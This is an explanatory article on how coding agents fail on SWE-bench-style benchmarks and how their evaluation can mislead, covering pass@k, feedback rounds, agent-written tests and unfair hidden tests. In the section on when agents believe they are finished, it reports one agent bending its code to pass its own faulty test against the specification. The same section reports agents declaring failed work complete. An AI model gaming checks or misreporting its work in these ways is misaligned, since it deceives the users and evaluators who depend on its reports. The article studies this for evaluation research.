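In 61 steps, the best agent found `figure.py`, the file that contains `__getstate__`, and correctly worked out that the resolution was doubling. It then tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that control how Matplotlib displays figures. But the doubling is part of how Matplotlib handles some screens, and the bug is that it saves a value that applies only to the current screen. The reference patch leaves the display code alone and restores the original resolution just before pickle stores the figure.

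The agent in this example found the right file and understood the symptom, but it never changed `__getstate__`, so its edit recall is zero. Kim and colleagues' script would not count this as an edit-quality failure. The same run can therefore be used as evidence that agents find the right code or that they edit the wrong place, depending on which steps a study counts.

Agents also treated a symptom in a SymPy task that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied. SymPy returned a wrong answer for a polynomial division. Two agents, OpenHands and Prometheus, focused on how one function handles symbols. The OpenHands patch gave the expected output on the agent's own tests but failed the project's test of the division method. The third agent, SWE-agent, resolved the task by adding a check that catches the bad simplification. The reference patch instead changes the function that converts fractions to polynomials.

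SWE-agent's success is one reason to be careful with the explanation for the 12 tasks. The researchers knew the reference patch when they judged the agents' work, so any different solution could look like a change at the wrong level. In one Django task, by their classification, the agent followed the fix suggested in the issue while the reference patch redesigned the code. That agent may have been wrong, but the tests may also have required something the issue did not mention. Each agent also attempted each task only once, although 19 failures on the same task are unlikely to be bad luck.

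The tasks are also not impossible for language models in general. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model left about 23 unresolved, so it must have resolved more than 30 of the 55 that none of the 19 agents resolved. The overall score is not enough to tell whether those include any of the 12, or whether the model had seen their solutions in training.

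### Do other studies find the same stages?

Fan, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (September 2026). They built their own scaffold, also called a harness, and used it to run four models on SWE-bench Verified: three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Mistral Medium 3.5. They then had GPT-5.5 read each unresolved run and identify the earliest stage that the agent did not complete correctly.

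The possible stages were finding the file, finding the right lines in it, writing the patch and checking the result. The last stage covers agents that wrote an essentially correct fix but did not test it, misread the test results or broke other tests. In the standard setup, the failures fell into these stages:

| Model | Unresolved runs | Finding the file | Finding the lines | Writing the patch | Checking the result |
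|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 374 | 56.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 280 | 44.3% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 171 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 64.9% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 157 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 60.3% | 7.1% |

Both studies find that weaker models more often fail to reach the right code, while stronger models more often reach it and write a bad patch. For the two stronger models here, patch-writing errors account for 60% to 65% of failures, close to the 60% to 69% that Kim and colleagues found with other models and scaffolds. One study used fixed formulas and the other used a language model's judgment, so a single faulty method is unlikely to explain the agreement. But both used the same 500 tasks and tests. If the tests wrongly reject a patch, both methods will usually count it as a patch-writing failure.

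The labels from GPT-5.5 also have weaknesses. GPT-5.5 received the issue, the files that the reference patch changes, the agent's patch and the last part of the trajectory. It did not receive the reference patch itself, so it had to infer which lines needed to change. It also did not receive the hidden test results, so it could easily miss a patch that broke other code. The pass-to-pass results are better evidence of such breakage. People checked only 50 of the stage labels, in three batches, and their agreement with GPT-5.5 ranged from 87.5% to 100% across the batches.

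The comparison with Majgaonkar and colleagues is less reassuring. They compared the final patches of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus with the reference patches and required a match on every file or every function. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

| Final patch changes | Failed patches | Successful patches |
|---|---|---|
| Every file in the reference patch | 59% to 67% | 92% to 96% |
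| Every function in the reference patch | 14% to 16% | 28% to 32% |

The paper's summary gives a higher file-level range for failed patches, 72% to 81%, but that comes from SWE-bench Lite.

The studies broadly agree that most failed agents reach the right files. They seem to conflict at the function level, since Kim and colleagues found that most failures of the stronger models came after the agent had edited the right functions. Part of the gap arises because Majgaonkar and colleagues use a stricter standard. They count a patch that changes only one of the two right functions as a miss, while Kim and colleagues count it as a hit. Edits that the agent later undid explain a little more of the gap, because they don't appear in the final patch.

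Neither difference can explain the results for successful patches. Majgaonkar and colleagues report that fewer than a third of successful patches change every function in the reference patch, but in Kim and colleagues' data, only 8.6% of successful runs had an edit recall below 0.8. Tasks average 2.1 functions, so an agent usually has to change all of them to score above 0.8. The two groups probably identify functions in different ways, and neither paper has evidence for which is right. An evaluator should not compare function-level figures across these studies until someone runs both methods on the same patches.

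### When the scaffold causes the failure

An agent can fail to find the right file because of its scaffold rather than a weakness in the model. Fan and colleagues tested this by removing the separate tools for reading, searching and editing, which left the agents with only a command line. Mistral Medium 3.5's resolve rate dropped from 68.6% to 45.4%, and the share of its failures that occurred at the file-finding stage rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. Without the tools, 32.8% of its runs ended with no edit to the source code, compared with 1.2% when it had them. Nemotron-3 550B's resolve rate rose slightly without the tools, from 65.8% to 69.4%.

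Kim and colleagues saw a similar change with Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose read failures rose from 10.7% of its failures in SWE-agent to 40.3% in the command-line scaffold. Views that the script missed could explain some of that increase, but not the drop in Mistral's resolve rate.

The model still affects which tasks an agent resolves more than the scaffold does. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds had the same outcome on 93% of the tasks. Both resolved nearly 80%, so they would have agreed on about 67% of the tasks even if their results were unrelated. Outcomes for different models within SWE-agent matched on 47% to 85% of the tasks. An evaluator who sees many search or read failures should therefore try the same model in a second scaffold before concluding that the model can't navigate a repository.

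## How self-correction and repeated attempts change the score

The failures described so far come from single runs that each ended with one patch. An agent may test and revise its patch many times during a run, and an evaluator may let it attempt the same task more than once. Researchers call both iteration, although the agent learns something different from each.

### Four kinds of iteration

Suppose the failed test in the week-number example checks exported reports, which the agent had overlooked. Iteration could lead to a better patch in four ways:

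- The agent writes its own tests and revises the patch until they pass. This tells it whether the code does what it intended. If it never thought about exported reports, its tests probably don't cover them either.
- The agent runs the tests already in the repository. These tell it whether the patch broke existing behavior, but they date from before the change and don't check week numbers.
- The agent sees the grading results and tries again. It now knows that an export test failed, and it may even see the value that the test expected.
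- The agent makes several independent attempts, and a person or program chooses one. Each attempt starts from the original code with no memory of the others, so the agent learns nothing new. The score improves only if the attempts differ and the chooser recognizes a good one.

An agent that runs its own tests or the repository's tests still submits one patch without seeing the hidden tests, so its score is an ordinary resolve rate. An agent that sees the grading results before trying again has information that a user with a new bug usually can't supply, because nobody has written the tests yet. A score of 70% after two attempts with this feedback is therefore a weaker result than 70% on the first attempt.

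When an agent makes several independent attempts at a task, its score depends on how one attempt is chosen for scoring. If the hidden tests are used to choose, the task counts as resolved whenever any attempt passes. A method that chooses without the hidden tests can at best match that score.

The open-source coding tool Aider scored models on two attempts and showed them the test errors in between. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repair with independent attempts that used a similar amount of computation, according to *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026). This is a fair way to judge repair because an evaluator can always use the computation for a repair round on a new attempt instead.

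### One success or every success

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1. A high pass@k is useful to someone who can recognize a correct patch among several, but a high pass^k matters more to someone who wants to rely on the agent every time.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent. For three attempts:

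- pass@3 = 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%
- pass^3 = 0.6³ = 21.6%

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the true chance. Instead, the evaluator runs the task n times, counts c successes and estimates both measures from those runs:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas average over every group of k runs. With 10 runs and 6 successes, there are 120 groups of three. Four of them contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so the estimates are 96.7% for pass@3 and 16.7% for pass^3.

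Putting the observed 60% into the simpler formulas would again give 93.6% and 21.6%. Those would be correct if the agent's true chance were exactly 60%, but 6 out of 10 is only an estimate. On average, the simpler formulas underestimate pass@k and overestimate pass^k, while counting groups gives the right value for both. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates the measure for each task and averages the results.

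### Attempts at the same task are correlated

An overall success rate of 60% does not mean that the agent has a 60% chance on every task. It may solve some tasks every time and others never. Three imaginary benchmarks show how much this matters:

| Tasks in the benchmark | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| It always solves 40%, solves another 40% half the time and never solves 20% | 60% | 75% | 45% |
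| It always solves 60% and never solves 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The three measures are closer together when the outcome depends more on the task. In the last row, extra attempts do not help.

Real results lie between these extremes. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on 284 tasks in answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganizing code. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold had a pass@1 of 43.5%. If every run had an independent 43.5% chance of success, its pass@3 would be 82% and its pass^3 would be 8%. Its actual pass^3 was 29.2%, so about two thirds of its successful runs came from tasks it solved all three times.

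*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that models were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once in three attempts as to succeed in all three. That is inconsistent for someone who needs a dependable agent, but it is more consistent than if attempts were independent and every task had a 43.5% chance of success, which would make the ratio about ten. The exact ratio may not hold for SWE-bench, because most of the SWE Atlas tasks are unlike bug fixes and a language model judges part of the work.

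Repeated attempts can fail in the same way. One task was to add a method to k6, a load-testing tool, that returns a stored result when a program calls it twice with the same address. Claude Sonnet 4.6's version ran the code again on every call, and it failed the same hidden test in all three attempts.

Correlation can also change a ranking. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark from November 2026, gave nine models 69 long tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and every step builds on the code that the agent wrote before. A run counts only if it passes all the steps. Each model had four attempts at each task:

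| Model | Runs that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once in four runs | Expected if every task had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 35% |

Claude Fable 5.1 is well ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on single runs but slightly behind when one success in four runs is enough. Gemini's successes are spread over more tasks, while Fable tends to solve the same ones again. The difference in the middle column is only two tasks, which is too small to establish that Gemini can solve more of them. Still, the results show that comparing one company's pass@4 score with another's pass@1 score can't settle which model is better.

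### Do longer runs or more testing lead to success?

Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at each of their 19 agents separately and found that every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. A long run may therefore be a bad sign, as one would expect if an agent that is stuck keeps trying.

They then compared different agents on the same task and found the opposite. On the 416 tasks that some agents resolved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

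Both results can be true because harder tasks take more steps and agents also differ in how many steps they usually take. In this invented example, the stronger agent always takes ten more steps than the weaker one:

| Task | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 steps, resolved | 20 steps, resolved |
| Medium | 45 steps, resolved | 35 steps, failed |
| Hard | 60 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

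Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones because it fails on the harder tasks. On the medium task, only the stronger agent succeeds, and its run is longer because it works more slowly. The example doesn't show whether extra steps help or hurt. Cutting the stronger agent's runs short might ruin its patches or make no difference.

A better comparison uses the same model on the same piece of work. Zeng and colleagues did this for the individual steps of their long tasks and found that passing and failing sessions took about the same time, with a median ratio of 1.05. They measured time instead of the number of actions, but the result suggests that much of the difference in both earlier comparisons came from differences between tasks and between agents.

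The evidence on testing has a similar weakness. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured validation effort, the share of its steps that an agent uses to check its work. Across the 19 agents, validation effort correlated with the resolve rate at +0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents that validated more tended to resolve more tasks, but this may be because better models do both. The Trae agent with the Doubao model resolved 78% of the tasks while using only 0.1% of its steps for validation.

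Agents also did not validate more when a task needed a larger patch. In a closer comparison, the strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation regardless of patch size, and the weak ones spent 12% to 19%. Validation effort therefore depends mostly on the agent. With only 19 agents, many of which share a scaffold or model family, it is hard to separate this effort from everything else that makes an agent good. An experiment that changes how much the same agent tests is more informative.

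### Telling agents to write more or fewer tests

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a scaffold that offers only a command line. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 created test files in only 2.4% of its runs but resolved 71.8% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 created them in 83.6% of its runs and resolved 74.4%.

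The researchers asked two models that wrote fewer tests to create at least one test file per task, and told two that wrote many not to create any. They compared the results with earlier runs under the standard prompt:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks resolved | Newly resolved and newly failed | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | 27 and 27 | +9.0% |
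| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | 17 and 22 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317 → 304 | 43 and 56 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300 → 291 | 48 and 57 | −32.9% |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine what a run costs. Kimi's input tokens fell by half, while its resolve rate fell by 2.6 percentage points. None of the changes in resolve rate was statistically significant.

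This does not prove that testing is useless. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss is quite possible. The agents could still run the repository's tests and try out code directly on the command line. Gemini 3 Pro already wrote tests for most tasks, so the instruction led it to start writing them on only 36.8% of tasks.

The GPT-5.2 row shows why results from single runs need caution. The total stayed the same, but the outcomes of 54 tasks changed. Some of those changes may come from the new prompt, but many are probably ordinary variation between runs. The researchers ran each prompt only once per task, so they couldn't measure that variation.

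The contents of the test files help explain the small effect. In the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 resolved with test files, those files contained an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. Agents often use a test to see what the code does, which can be helpful, but they still have to decide whether the printed value is right.

### Good tests help and bad tests hurt

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, changed the quality of the tests and kept the repair agent the same. Their system works as follows:

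1. A test agent reads the issue and the original code and writes a test. It does not see any patch.
2. A program checks that the test fails on the original code and then locks it.
3. A repair agent writes a patch. If the patch fails the test, the repair agent sees the output and can revise its code up to five times, but it can't change the test.
4. As soon as the patch passes, the program submits it for grading by the hidden tests.

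If the test agent can't produce a test that fails on the original code, the program submits the repair agent's first patch. The researchers used Qwen-3.5-35B for both agents and then replaced or trained parts of the system. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | No tests | 61.2% |
| Original Qwen | Original Qwen | 57.3% |
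| Original Qwen | GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% |
| Trained Qwen | No tests | 68.3% |
| Trained Qwen | Trained Qwen | 72.6% |

The agent did worse with tests written by the same model than with no tests. This is probably because some correct first patches failed a wrong test, and the agent then changed them. Tests that were too easy can't explain the drop, because without tests, the agent would have submitted the same wrong patches anyway.

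Only 22.2% of the original Qwen model's attempts produced a test that failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch. Training raised this to 62.2%. But most of the 11.4-point improvement came from training the repair agent, which gained 7.1 points without any tests. The tests added the other 4.3. The complete system also uses more computation than the original agent, and Tao and colleagues did not check what score extra independent attempts would reach with the same amount of computation.

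The system worked well on one Django task. The repair agent's first patch checked the type of a value called `real_apps` only if the value was not empty, so it did not check an empty list. The separate test covered that case and failed. The agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the patch passed.

An agent that wrote both the patch and the test might have overlooked the empty list in both. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind, in which an agent had to write a function that recognizes when a library item is not a book. The agent tested the function on "DVD", "Audiobook", "paperback" and "Hardcover", and every test passed. The hidden tests also included "dvd" and "audio cassette" in lower case, which the function did not recognize.

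Liu and colleagues built a scaffold, DeskCheck, that prompts the model to trace through the code, compare the patch with each requirement in the issue, and list unusual inputs before it writes tests. MiniMax-M3 resolved 65.3% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeskCheck, compared with 54.7% with a minimal scaffold. The average cost per task rose from $0.41 to $0.52. DeskCheck changes every stage of the work, so the gain can't be credited to better tests alone.

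The researchers also checked whether DeskCheck's gain was due to chance. Across three models, there were 220 cases in which DeskCheck resolved a task and the ordinary scaffold did not. Two more attempts with the ordinary scaffold resolved 37 of them, or 17%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, although the researchers did not rerun DeskCheck on the same tasks, and some of its successes might not be repeated.

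### When an agent believes it is finished

An agent's own tests also influence when it stops. Zeng and colleagues found that agents working on the study's long tasks typically stopped once the public tests or the agents' own tests passed. The public tests are samples that the agent can run while it works, but the hidden tests usually check other cases.

In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to build a program that calculates the layout of a web page. Its program passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are elements that text flows around. Only 2 of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. Passing the public tests was therefore weak evidence that the program was correct, and tests written by the agent could easily have repeated its misunderstanding of the specification.

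In another task, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server and wrote a faulty test for the command that moves messages. It then reversed the order of the command's arguments to pass that test, even though the official specification in its workspace gave the correct order.

Successful runs checked the code against something the agent had not written more often than failing ones did. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing test program for the protocol, ran it and fixed the bugs it revealed. In a failing run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code against only one other implementation.

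Lack of time rarely explains why agents stopped. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. To see what the agents believed about their work, the researchers classified 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway.

Agents also reported success without reservation in 73% of the steps that passed, so such a report is weak evidence that a step passed. Out of 100 typical steps, 65 fail and 35 pass. The agents report about 34 of the failures and 26 of the passes as complete. So 57% of these reports are wrong, only slightly below the 65% failure rate for all steps.

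Some models' reports of completing a step are more informative than others'. Of the steps Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete, 26% had failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%. An evaluator still needs to run the hidden tests for both models.

Making an agent continue after its first passing test may help. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), three models wrote tests and code together and revised both over several rounds. DeepSeek was less likely to stop after its first success and improved the most. But the models differed in other ways too, so this was not a controlled comparison of stopping rules.

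### How many rounds of feedback are worthwhile?

Kiecker and colleagues measured the success rate after each of up to ten repair rounds, using three inexpensive models and six combinations of tool and task. The tasks were small, such as writing a function or translating code. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and gains fell to almost nothing shortly after rounds five to seven.

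The gain from the first repair round depended heavily on whether the model had already seen the tests. With OpenCodeInterpreter, the tests could appear in the original request or only in feedback after a failed attempt. The first repair round raised the success rate by an average of 4.6% when the request included the tests, and by 871%, or nearly tenfold, when it didn't. Later rounds looked similar in both versions. Most of the larger gain came from seeing the tests, so it would be misleading to credit it to the model's ability to find its own mistakes.

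Other studies also found that later repair rounds help less. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), seven models repaired their solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The first repair round added 2.4 to 9.8 percentage points, and rounds after the second added very little. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) found that every model fixed a smaller share of its remaining failures in the third round than in the second. One entry passed 44.3% in the first round but fixed 66.0% of its failures, a larger share than several models that had started ahead of it. A model's first-attempt score is therefore a poor guide to how much feedback will help it.

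Feedback can be especially useful when one error hides another. *EvidenT* (2026) tested agents that repair software packages that fail to build. When the limit rose from one round to three, GPT-5-mini's success rate increased from 28.8% to 53.9%, and Qwen3-max's from 14.6% to 26.0%. Fixing the first error often let the build continue and reveal the next one. This feedback is also realistic, because anyone who maintains a package can rebuild it and read the errors.

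Human developers likewise revise a pull request after receiving comments on it. The agents in a study by the evaluation organization METR, discussed later, had a single attempt and no chance to revise in response to comments.

More feedback can also leave the software worse. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) describes agents that built an instant-messaging application and received a list of failures after each round. In the third round, a team using DeepSeek v4 Pro fixed profile editing and the documentation but broke user search, friend requests and message sending. Its score fell from 80.9 to 66.0. Reporting only the best round or only the last round would hide this drop.

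### Saving a good version before the agent spoils it

A simple defense is to save working versions as the agent works. This could have rescued the five runs described earlier, whose destroyed fixes passed the hidden tests once restored.

However, Kim and colleagues identified those fixes using the reference patch, which a working agent doesn't have. They suggest saving an edit when it passes the repository's existing tests. Those tests could help reject an edit that breaks something, but many also pass on the original code, so they can't identify the edit that fixes the bug. The agent needs its own fail-to-pass test to do that, and the original Qwen model in *ExecCritic* seldom managed to write one.

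The same researchers also tried feedback that doesn't need the reference patch. When GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had opened for the same task, it received a message saying the file was relevant. GPT-5's resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost. A difference this large could arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the benefit is uncertain.

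About half of the messages pointed to files that the reference patch does not change, which may explain some of the losses. When the researchers used the reference patch to choose the files, the gain was 4.6 points and statistically significant. Choosing files this way requires already having a solution, and even the version that doesn't use the reference patch requires six other models to work on the task first.

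## Checking whether the tests rejected a correct patch

Kim and colleagues, like the other researchers who studied failed runs, relied on the hidden tests to decide which patches were wrong. An evaluator who wants to know whether a rejected patch was correct has to judge the tests as well as the patch.

### How a correct patch fails

OpenAI calls a test narrow if it enforces an implementation detail that the task leaves open. One example is in the task `pylint-4551`, from the Pylint project. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes, and a user reported that it ignored type hints, the labels that tell a reader what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function named `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the issue does not mention the name. If an agent solves the problem without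 creating a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, so the failure does not show whether the diagrams are right.

A narrow test can also accept only one of several reasonable values. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The only request in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test requires the field to return exactly `0-0-0`. A patch that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

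A wide test checks behavior that isn't in the task description. In `sympy-18199`, the function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is always a solution, and a user reported that the function left it out. The pull request that fixed this bug also fixed two other issues with the same function. Its tests cover all three, but the task description only mentions the missing solution. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

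Sometimes the test contradicts the task text. In `pylint-4661`, a user asked for Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder and follow a common standard, which would put the data in `~/.local/share`. The test requires the data to be in Pylint's cache folder instead. An agent that does what the user asked will fail, and none of the 30 best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard resolved this task.

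Finally, a correct patch can fail because of the grading setup, even when the tests are fair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, describes a task where every correct patch also updates a sample configuration file. The hidden tests include their own changes to that file. The old grading script could not apply those changes on top of the agent's version, so it could not install the tests. Across two models, 44 runs failed because of conflicts like this.

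### OpenAI's two audits

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. There were 138. At least six software engineers reviewed each one independently, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks (calculated) |
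|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500. The 362 tasks that o3 did solve consistently got no such review, so this audit does not show how many of them are flawed. The rate among them is probably lower, since o3 passed their tests, but a model can pass a narrow test by happening to make the same choice as the original developer.

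OpenAI's summary slightly overstates its results. It describes all 59.4% as having tests that reject correct submissions, but the detailed findings also include faults in the problem description and the seven miscellaneous cases. Narrow and wide tests together account for 75 tasks.

The July 2026 audit covered SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected each repository and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were found broken, or 34.1%.

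OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests. The first two are new names for narrow and wide tests. The term "underspecified prompt" places the fault in the task text instead of the test, which makes sense because changing either one can remove the mismatch.

Low-coverage tests let incomplete patches pass, so they should not count toward false rejections. The two reviews also differed most on these tests. Engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves about 180 faulty tasks in the engineers' review and 170 in the agent-assisted review. By either count, close to a quarter of SWE-Bench Pro had a main fault that could make a correct patch fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark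 and called for new ones that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Checking every task with a language model

Both audits reviewed only tasks that looked suspicious. Aggarwal and Hu wanted a method practical enough to apply to every task. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the task text and the tests, without the repository or the reference patch. Each model listed what the fail-to-pass tests require, marked each requirement as stated, settled by convention or open, and described a reasonable fix that would violate each open one. It then scored the task from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 means some reasonable correct fix would fail. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models gave it at least a 3.

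The researchers tried the method on 206 tasks where earlier human reviews and agent results had indicated whether the tests were fair. It flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with overly strict tests and 4 of the 94 tasks with fair ones. These were clear cases, and its accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. It then flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). All the judging cost $94.

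A flag is only an opinion about a test, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran an experiment on the flagged Verified tasks:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to loosen only the requirements that the task text leaves open. It did not see any agent's patch.
2. The loosened tests had to fail on the original code, pass with the reference patch and pass with every patch that had passed before.
3. The researchers collected 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions that had failed fail-to-pass tests but no pass-to-pass tests, and graded them again.

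Of these patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. For comparison, the researchers made the model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks. The researchers read some of the newly passing patches from each, and in four of the tasks the patches had missed a case closely related to the reported bug. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong in the same way.

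Another weakness of the method is that one of the two judges was the same model that rewrote the tests, so when it loosened a flagged test, it was partly repeating its earlier judgment. The regraded patches are better evidence because the agents wrote them long before and the model never saw them.

The results give a rough upper limit on how many failures are false rejections. GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold, a combination Kim and colleagues also studied, failed 141 tasks in its leaderboard submission, and 50 of the failed patches (35%) passed the loosened tests. Most false rejections would be among the edit-quality failures, so that group is probably smaller than the test results indicate, although many of its patches are wrong.

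### Why a smaller check found almost none

METR found a much lower rate of wrong rejections. In a study of whether maintainers would merge agents' patches, it asked maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for one issue (3.7%). METR also reasoned that human reviewers had already removed unfair tests when they created SWE-bench Verified, so it assumed no false rejections in its main analysis.

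| Check | Tasks examined | How they were chosen | Tasks with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 (59%) |
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 | All of five leading submissions failed | 14 (35%) |
| METR, Verified | 27 | Failed patches from a pilot and a later check | 1 (4%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | 500 | Every task | 117 (23%) |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 (70%) or 249 (87%) |
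| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | 731 | Every public task | 258 (35%) |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 50 of which have tests that reject every reasonable patch. An agent that solves 40% of the fair tasks leaves 270 fair tasks and the 50 faulty ones unsolved, so 16% of its failures are on faulty tasks. An agent that solves 90% of the fair tasks leaves 45 fair tasks and the same 50 faulty ones, which raises the share to 53%. As agents solve more of the fair tasks, the faulty ones make up a larger share of their failures. For this reason, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying OpenAI's 59.4% to the whole benchmark.

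The checks also used different criteria. OpenAI's engineers looked for flaws that would make a task extremely difficult or impossible. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task if even one reasonable fix would fail the tests, and the top 30 submissions still resolve the flagged tasks 31% of the time on average. METR's maintainers judged particular patches, so a wrong patch doesn't count as a false rejection, however unfair the test is. Maintainers also reject patches for poor style. They accepted only about 68% of the human-written reference patches, so they would have rejected some patches that do what the issue requires.

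The choice of projects does not seem to explain METR's low figure. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 Verified tasks from the same three projects, or 23%, the same rate as for the whole benchmark. Chance may explain part of the low figure, because with one case in 27, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%. That interval also assumes random selection, which METR says it did not use. The check is too small to justify assuming that the tests never reject a correct patch, especially for agents stronger than the ones METR studied, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

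The disagreement between OpenAI and Brand and Denain is harder to explain. Brand and Denain found 14 faulty tasks and estimated from them that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark is faulty. They judged strictly to find an upper limit, and counted one task as faulty because its issue mentioned negative hours but its tests also covered negative minutes. The 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty make up 16% of the benchmark, even if none of the 362 tasks it didn't review is faulty. The two groups must therefore have judged some tasks differently. OpenAI's figure is based on much more review, and the later results from Aggarwal and Hu are closer to it. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's analysis, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the 5% to 10% estimate.

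### Are never-solved tasks too hard or unfair?

None of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied resolved a certain 55 Verified tasks, either because the agents fell short or because the tests may be faulty. New evidence suggests that the tests are faulty for most such tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions resolved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% resolved. Difficulty alone does not explain this gap, because among tasks that human reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions resolved on average 41% of the flagged tasks and 93% of the others.

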